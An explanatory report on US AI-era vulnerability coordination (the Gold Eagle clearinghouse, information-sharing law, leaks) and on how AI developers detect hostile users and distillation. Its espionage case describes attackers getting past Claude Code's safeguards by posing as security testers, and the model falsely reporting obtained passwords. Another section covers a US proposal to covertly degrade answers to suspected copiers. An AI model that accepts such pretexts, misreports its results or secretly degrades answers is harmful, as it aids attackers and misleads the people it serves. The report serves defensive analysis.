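Gold Eagle handles only flaws. Companies should keep reporting active attacks through existing channels, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

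### One flaw's path through Gold Eagle

Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find the flaw in the hospital's image reader, which is an open-source program. Official statements suggest that the report would go through these steps:

1. **Intake.** The researcher reports the flaw. Gold Eagle works with VINCE, a reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. Anyone can use VINCE, even anonymously, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.
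2. **Validation.** Gold Eagle's software checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. If the report qualifies, it opens a case in VINCE.
3. **Ranking.** Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is.
4. **Notice.** The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long experience of this work, contacts the maintainers.
5. **Patch.** The maintainers write and test a fix, possibly with help from the clearinghouse's engineers.
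6. **Distribution.** Gold Eagle sends the fix, or advice on how to manage without one, to agencies, software companies and operators such as the hospital.

Much of this path existed before Gold Eagle. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes an August 14 fact sheet in which CISA called VINCE its primary disclosure tool and Gold Eagle an additional reporting channel. Gold Eagle mainly adds software that can process AI-generated reports in bulk and a promise to coordinate who scans what.

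When the White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, it said the program had already begun taking in and ranking cybersecurity vulnerabilities (White House, 2026). The announcement left out most of the operating rules, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

| Step | What the government has not explained |
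|---|---|
| Intake | Which companies take part, and how others can join |
| Validation | How the program chooses which software to scan |
| Ranking | Whether all flaws go to the same people in the same way |
| Notice | How long findings stay inside the program, and whether a software company may warn its own customers |
| Patch | Whether anyone has to write or install a fix |
| Distribution | Who can see unpatched flaws, how the program guards them, and how fixes reach machines that are hard to update |

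Anthropic has said it will take part in the Trump administration's vulnerability clearinghouse, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the administration has not named the participants. At the launch, officials were still building a system to share information about flaws without leaking it (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of how it stores unpatched flaws would help a thief. But it could publish a deadline for disclosure without revealing anything about a particular flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long published its deadline, which is normally 90 days.

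The government does not appear to have published any results by early December, such as how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed or how quickly maintainers had fixed them. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, urged the government to measure from the outset. Without figures from before the launch, nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

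### Too few people to fix the flaws

Moussouris's main criticism is that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. In *Gold Eagle*, a post for her consulting firm, Luta Security, she writes that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic reported, or about 6 percent. She also says Anthropic's public dashboard had stayed at 27 fixes since May 22, which does not match the count of 97.

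A simple calculation shows how far a clearinghouse can help. Each week, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by

new reports − duplicates − fixes

Suppose maintainers receive 100 valid reports a week, of which 40 are duplicates, and can fix 20 flaws a week. Even if Gold Eagle removes every duplicate, the backlog grows by 40 flaws a week, or more than 2,000 a year. To stop it growing, maintainers would have to fix three times as many flaws. AI can write patches, but people still need to review them because automated checks miss some mistakes.

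Ranking flaws better would help more than removing duplicates. If only five of the 60 distinct flaws each week are dangerous, maintainers who know which five can fix them all and still have time for 15 others. The government can help rank flaws because it knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting.

No single ranking will suit every organization, though. Moussouris notes that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's patching directive depend on the organization. The image-reader flaw is urgent for a hospital but irrelevant to a bank that does not use the program. Gold Eagle could rank flaws by facts that are the same for everyone, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and let each organization assess the rest.

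Gold Eagle may also be short of staff. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a program of this size. The outlet warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, was less worried about validation, because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. If Lorenc is right, more of the reports will describe real flaws, and the people who write fixes will come under more pressure.

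Speed still matters once a fix exists. Attackers can use AI to build a working attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days. The hospital then has to test and install the patch, which can be slow on medical equipment. Moussouris wants governments to fund open-source maintainers and consider making commercial software companies legally liable for flaws. Those measures would address the shortage more directly than a clearinghouse would. But liability would need new laws, and Executive Order 14409, which created Gold Eagle, provided no new money.

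### Akrites, Athena and the government's role

Private groups had set up several similar programs within weeks of Gold Eagle's launch.

| Program | Who runs it | Named supporters | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software |
| Athena | Chainguard | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Brings together findings about open-source software |
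| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | None named | Sells fixes |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Anthropic says it will join | Collects, checks and ranks reports, and distributes fixes |

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and the government did not need to step in. But he also wanted to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with companies, so he objects to a new body more than to any government role. Moussouris similarly argues that the Treasury lacks both a mission to coordinate the handling of flaws and the trust that CERT/CC built with researchers over decades. The Treasury's involvement makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws.

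These critics have interests of their own. Lorenc's company runs Athena, and Moussouris advises organizations on handling flaws. Still, their doubts about scanning are hard to answer. Gold Eagle can stop its participants from examining the same program twice, but outside researchers will scan whatever they choose and report to the maintainers directly.

The government has a stronger case for helping to distribute fixes. Companies often build open-source code into their products without documenting it, so users may not know that a flaw affects them. After the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. An open-source foundation can publish a patch, but it doesn't know which hospitals and water companies need it.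 Lorenc agreed that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for the government.

### Why companies hesitate to share

A company that reports a flaw mostly helps others but bears the risks itself. If the flaw is in its own product and has no fix, a leak of the report could expose its customers to attack. The report might also prompt a lawsuit or give a regulator evidence that the company was careless.

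Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government has given little detail about how it would protect companies that volunteer information about vulnerabilities and threats. He cites the software company SolarWinds. After Russian hackers used its product to break into customers' systems, American regulators sued the company over its statements about security.

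Banks have another reason for caution. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says it would not be surprising if regulators made Gold Eagle part of what they expect of banks. A bank that received a warning and did not act on it could then be in a worse position than one that never joined.

### The 2015 law that protects sharing

The main law addressing these fears is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as CISA, the agency. The law lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of software flaws as well as signs of an attack, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks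 malicious files.

Suppose the hospital's staff find malicious software on a server. They send CISA a hash of the file and the address it contacted, after removing any patient details that they know are not directly related to the threat. If they follow the law's rules:

- nobody can successfully sue the hospital for sharing the information;
- competing hospitals can exchange it without breaking antitrust law;
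- journalists and others cannot get it through a public-records request;
- the hospital does not lose its right to keep related legal advice confidential;
- regulators face limits on using it against the hospital.

The protection covers only the sharing of information, so a patient could still sue the hospital over the break-in for leaving an old flaw unpatched. The law also fits AI incidents poorly. If a bad update makes the assistant drop allergies from letters, with no attacker or security flaw involved, a report about it probably falls outside both definitions.

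The law was in force in early December 2026 but was set to expire on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and companies lost its protection the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions. The latest, part of a temporary spending bill, moved the end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026)).

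The Trump administration wants to renew the law for ten years, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a simple renewal. He insists that a long-term version include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

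On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another temporary spending bill that would extend the law again. Matishak (2026) adds in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that leadership of Paul's committee will change next year, which could make a longer renewal easier.

If the law lapsed, companies could still legally share information, but their lawyers would have to judge the risk of each report, and defenders may not have time to wait. A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Contracts between the clearinghouse and its participants could replace some of the protection, such as confidentiality, but could not stop outsiders from suing.

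### A sharing center for AI threats

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which members warn each other about attacks. The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed one for AI threats, the AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with help from CAISI and the White House's cyber office. The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and the launch statement for Gold Eagle does not mention it.

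An AI-ISAC would still be needed alongside Gold Eagle. If criminals found a prompt that made several hospitals' AI assistants reveal records, there might be no software patch to distribute, but other hospitals would want to see the prompt the same day. The center could also pass on warnings from AI developers that detect hostile groups using their models.

Existing ISACs may be able to do some of this. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" when attackers use AI to write the messages. If so, banks could keep warning each other through their existing center. Attacks on the models are a better reason for a new center, because hospitals, banks and government offices may all use the same model, and no single industry's center reaches them all.

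CISA's January 2025 playbook was an earlier attempt to organize voluntary cooperation on AI security. It described what companies could usefully report about AI incidents and flaws, and what CISA would do with the information. The plan depended on CISA having the staff and relationships to act on the reports. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the Trump administration has since shrunk the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. Companies can still follow the playbook's advice on what to report, but they have less reason to expect a quick response.

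### When word of the PHP flaws leaked

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. In October 2026, word of the flaws got out before they were fixed. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026).

Word of PHP2Shell had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026).

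AI makes even a vague leak about a vulnerability dangerous. Someone who hears only that PHP has a serious flaw can use a capable model to search the code for it. Once the fix is out, they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

The leak also shows the risk of a clearinghouse warning many organizations early. If each organization that knows about a flaw has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent when ten organizations know and about 63 percent when 100 do. Gold Eagle should therefore tell only a few organizations until a patch is ready, and then tell everyone at once. A few operators, such as a hospital that cannot quickly switch off a vulnerable machine, may need earlier warning. Often the clearinghouse could tell them how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

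### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) leaves out the methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

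Such a weakness does not fit Gold Eagle's path well. The image reader's maintainer can fix a flaw in it, but thousands of unrelated products may use the same encryption algorithm. Fixing the weakness means replacing the algorithm in all of them, which can take years. Publishing the details immediately would expose everyone who had not yet replaced it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A hospital cannot tell which of its systems are affected and can only follow general advice to adopt the new standards. Outside researchers cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided some independent confirmation. After a US briefing, it said the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and it also saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026).

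The secret also may not last, because two companies made such discoveries separately and a third could do the same, perhaps in another country. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), favoring careful disclosure but opposing any slowdown in research. Telling the government first was reasonable here because officials can start moving the most sensitive networks before attackers know what to look for. It would have been much harder to justify if the public warning had come a year later.

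### Who should hold unpatched flaws?

A clearinghouse has to store details of flaws that attackers would pay a great deal for. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot", since a thief could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. The number of flaws in the store depends on how long each one stays there:

flaws in the store = new flaws per week × average weeks until a fix

If 200 flaws arrive each week and each takes ten weeks to fix, the store holds about 2,000 unfixed flaws at any time. Cutting the wait to two weeks reduces that to 400. The shortage of people who write fixes therefore also makes the store more dangerous, because more unfixed flaws build up in it.

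Reporting a flaw to several programs can make a leak more likely. If a finder sends the same description to Gold Eagle, Akrites, Athena and the maintainer, there are four copies to steal. If each place had an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one copy leaking would be about 19 percent. It would be safer to keep the full description in one place and give the other programs only what they need to avoid duplicate work. The clearinghouse could also encrypt the description so that only the maintainer and the assigned analysts could read it, and delete the technical details once users have had time to install the fix.

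Another worry about a government store of vulnerabilities is that an agency might keep a flaw for its own use. The June order directs the Treasury to work with the NSA on the clearinghouse. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about a flaw in a widely used program could help it do either.

The best-known warning against keeping vulnerabilities secret is EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for years before it was stolen, and the thieves published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, organizations would have had more time to install a patch, though hospitals that did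 not install the March patch might not have installed an earlier one either.

The US government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Agencies argue that some flaws let them watch terrorists or hostile states, and that disclosing every one would leave American spies at a disadvantage. That argument is strongest for flaws an agency found itself and much weaker for flaws that outsiders report to get them fixed, because companies would stop reporting flaws if they suspected that the NSA might keep them secret. The White House's launch statement does not say whether flaws reported to Gold Eagle can enter this process.

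Gold Eagle could settle the matter with a public rule. It would promise to pass every confirmed flaw to the maintainer within a few days, bar agencies from delaying the notice or using the report for attacks, and let an outside inspector check the records. The NSA would lose little, since most finders will still report to maintainers first, and companies would have a much better reason to send the clearinghouse what they find.

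## Detecting hostile groups that use or copy AI models

Attackers who use a commercial AI model leave records with the company that runs it. AI developers therefore hold threat intelligence that governments usually lack, and several now publish reports on the groups they catch. Developers can also use these records to detect a rival company querying a model in bulk to copy its abilities.

### What companies and governments can see

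Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network. The AI company can see what the group asks the model to do, but may not know who the group's members are or what they do with other tools. An intelligence agency may already be watching the group's servers, but it normally cannot read the prompts unless the company shares them, voluntarily or under a court order.

| | AI company | Government |
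|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Those of its own users, if it keeps them | Only what companies share or the law compels |
| Identity | Payment details, internet addresses, working habits | Intercepted messages, informants, allied agencies |
| Use of other AI models | Very little | Reports from several companies |
| Harm to victims | Stolen files, if the attacker gives them to the model | Victims' reports and police investigations |

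An AI company can see documents that a foreign intelligence service would normally need a spy to get. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a researcher who used its Claude model to help write quarterly progress reports on toxin research under a state program. The researcher told the model to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague.

### From a flagged request to a warning

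Companies keep the details of their detection systems secret, but the work generally goes in this order:

1. A classifier screens requests and replies for signs of misuse such as malware. The company can block a request at once or put the account on a list for review.
2. The company looks for related accounts that share payment details, network addresses or patterns of behavior. These links can mislead. Anthropic found one account that belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers.
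3. Investigators read the activity in sequence and look for an innocent explanation. A security firm testing the hospital's defenses, for example, may ask for much the same things as a burglar.
4. They compare what they find with outside threat intelligence. Anthropic's identification of one espionage group as Russian fit public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had already described the group's trick of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi.
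5. The company suspends the accounts. Acting early protects victims, while waiting may help investigators find the rest of the group. If the attackers stole a customer's access key, the company also has to help that customer.
6. It warns victims, government agencies and other companies, and may publish a report.

In April 2026 the White House said in a memo that it would share intelligence on distillation campaigns with AI companies, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

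### Why most alarms are false

As with the vetting of staff, even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when hostile ones are rare. Suppose a company has one million accounts, of which ten are hostile. Its detector catches 90 percent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

hostile accounts flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

innocent accounts flagged = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

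More than 99 percent of the flagged accounts belong to innocent customers. If each review takes two hours, one investigator will need about a year to check them all. Closing all the accounts automatically would stop nine attackers but also cut off 1,000 honest customers.

A second check makes the list of flagged accounts much shorter. Suppose account linking also catches 90 percent of hostile accounts, wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first detector's. Requiring both signals leaves about eight hostile accounts and ten innocent ones on the list, but misses two hostile accounts instead of one. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, both checks could flag a security firm that writes attack code from several accounts, so a person should review flagged accounts before the company closes any.

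### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example of this work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

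The operators had told the model that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Each small task looked legitimate on its own, so the campaign went unnoticed at first. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Investigators found that the group had made thousands of requests at its peak, several per second, faster than a person could type. The model was also taking in much more data than it wrote, a sign that it was sorting stolen files.

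Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. Detection probably limited the damage but came too late to prevent the break-ins. The company did not say how long the group had been active.

The most quoted figure is that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated this figure, which depends on how one measures work. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting data, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints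 of these ranges, people contributed only 4 or 5 percent of the total time. The model's work was unreliable. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as server addresses and file hashes) that other organizations can look for in their own logs. Outsiders also could not check the attribution to China without this evidence. File hashes might have helped less than usual, because the group mostly used common testing tools that legitimate security firms also use. Server addresses would have been more useful. Anthropic may have shared them privately with the victims it knew about, but that would not have helped any victims it had missed. When Anthropic mentioned the campaign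 again in September 2026, it described the state sponsorship as "suspected".

### What the 2026 reports count

Anthropic published more technical evidence in its September 2026 report. One case was a network of more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The conversations looked like ordinary role-play, and the operators used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies, so no single company could see the whole scheme. Anthropic listed web domains, a server address and app packages that others could search for.

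That report covers selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking and fraud to biology and distillation. An earlier study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), compared the behavior of 832 Claude accounts with a standard catalog of attackers' methods. Anthropic had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3 percent, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

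OpenAI mostly reports on operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and covert propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank with copied academic work on its website. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

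The newest of these reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8 and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operation ran a research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. These employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced most of the center's published research, so an investigator who looked only at the chat records would have missed most of the operation.

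Just Security notes that Google's threat intelligence group reported an increase in attempts to copy Google's Gemini models over the preceding year.

None of these figures measures how common misuse is. A company may ban more accounts because attacks have increased, because its detectors have improved or because it has more customers. The 67.3 percent describes only the people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than those it missed. Regular figures on how long groups were active before detection and how many suspensions companies reversed on appeal would be more informative than a few striking cases.

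Companies also choose which cases to publicize. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group generated comments claiming that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. The accounts may well have been part of a covert campaign, but many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, and OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs those data centers. Such a report would be easier to trust if an independent reviewer could examine the evidence.

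### How copying shows up in the traffic

Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing systems. Large-scale copying looks different from ordinary use. The firm that supplies the hospital's assistant sends requests about patients, and its traffic rises and falls with the hospital's daily schedule. Someone copying a model may send thousands or millions of queries on one topic, from new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately and share registration and payment details. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists these signs of copying among the warning signs in the September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA.

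The pattern may be visible only when many accounts are examined together. Anthropic says that a campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fake accounts. A busy business customer could easily match the average of about 850 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds. The company published these minimum totals for five Chinese developers, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

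| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that they were active for the full three months. An exchange is one request and its reply, and not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

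Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them together. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to copy its models, asks some suspicious users to verify their identity, and shows only summaries of the model's reasoning, which are less useful than the full reasoning for training another model.

The US agencies recommend a more troubling measure. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, they want developers to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected copiers. The developer would not tell the account holder. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If a developer wrongly suspected the hospital's supplier, the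 discharge letters could get worse and nobody would know why. An identity check is a better first step because an honest customer can pass it.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

The advisory of September 8 names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also say that copying is the core of the companies' development strategy.

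The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed it. Anthropic's September report names five of the same six companies, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the agencies probably relied partly on AI developers' own records.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promises countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies over it. Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted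 to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story.

The charge of double standards has some merit, since American AI developers face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work without permission. But in Xinhua's account, the ministry did not address the claims about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Paying with a stolen card is fraud whether or not distillation is acceptable, and it is different from using a Chinese model that anyone may download.

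### How much does distillation explain?

An official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

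The more than 300 documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice has spread from university experiments to Chinese industry, but not how much ability it transferred. The number of queries is a poor guide to that. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's reported total for May to July 2026 is about 30,000 times as large, but is unlikely to have brought 30,000 times the benefit. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

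The agencies link DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models to copying and call V3's reported $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. However, several of the American models on their list, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. Some of the older GPT-4 models could have contributed to the originals.

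The best test of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but outsiders cannot do this. A rougher test may be whether that progress slows as detection improves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that developers who depend on distillation will struggle as this happens. But if Chinese progress slows in 2027, the tighter chip rules of November 2026 could be just as much the cause. The evidence so far supports the claim that distillation has contributed substantially, but not that it is the main contributor.

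### Models that run out of sight

AI companies can detect an attacker only if the attacker uses a model that a company runs. A group that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so monitoring mainly delays hostile groups' access to the newest abilities. Strict monitoring also gives these groups a reason to switch to open-weight models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, shortens the delay, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to models that others distill from Claude.

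Defenders then have to rely on other evidence, such as logs from the hospital's servers or a seized computer. A cloud company that rents out the machines knows who pays the bill but may not know what the model is doing. Confidential computing is designed to hide this activity from the cloud company. A developer that runs its own model in a protected area can also run a classifier there and release only the warnings, but investigators may then have no conversation to read.

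### Whose conversations can a company share?

Investigators need records that some customers want deleted. A hospital, for example, may well ask its AI developer to keep no copies of patients' letters. Anthropic argues that it cannot safely offer its most capable biology features without retaining some data. A developer could keep records for a short, fixed period and require investigators to log a reason for opening them, though an attacker who is willing to wait might outlast that period.

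The records can also include data from people who never chose to use the company's service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Another had exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Such material would interest American intelligence agencies, and foreign customers may reasonably wonder what happens to their own prompts. If they switch to open-weight models, American companies will lose sales and detect less misuse.

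US law restricts when communications providers may voluntarily give the government the contents of messages, with exceptions for emergencies. It is unsettled how far these limits apply to chatbots. If an agency asks a company to search users' conversations, a court might decide that the company was acting for the government, and the search could then require a warrant.

Sharing between AI companies raises similar questions, but the need for it is clear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile groups may use different models at different stages of their work. The September advisory calls for model developers, cloud companies and resellers to pool what they know, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who should organize this or what legal protection companies would need. The proposed AI-ISAC could organize it, and the 2015 sharing law covers some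 of the exchange.

Companies could begin by sharing server addresses and malware hashes, which help another company find related accounts without revealing what anyone typed. Payment details and names are more sensitive, so a company should share them only after a person has investigated. In the example with one million accounts, a company that shared every name its first detector flagged would report about 110 innocent customers for each hostile one.
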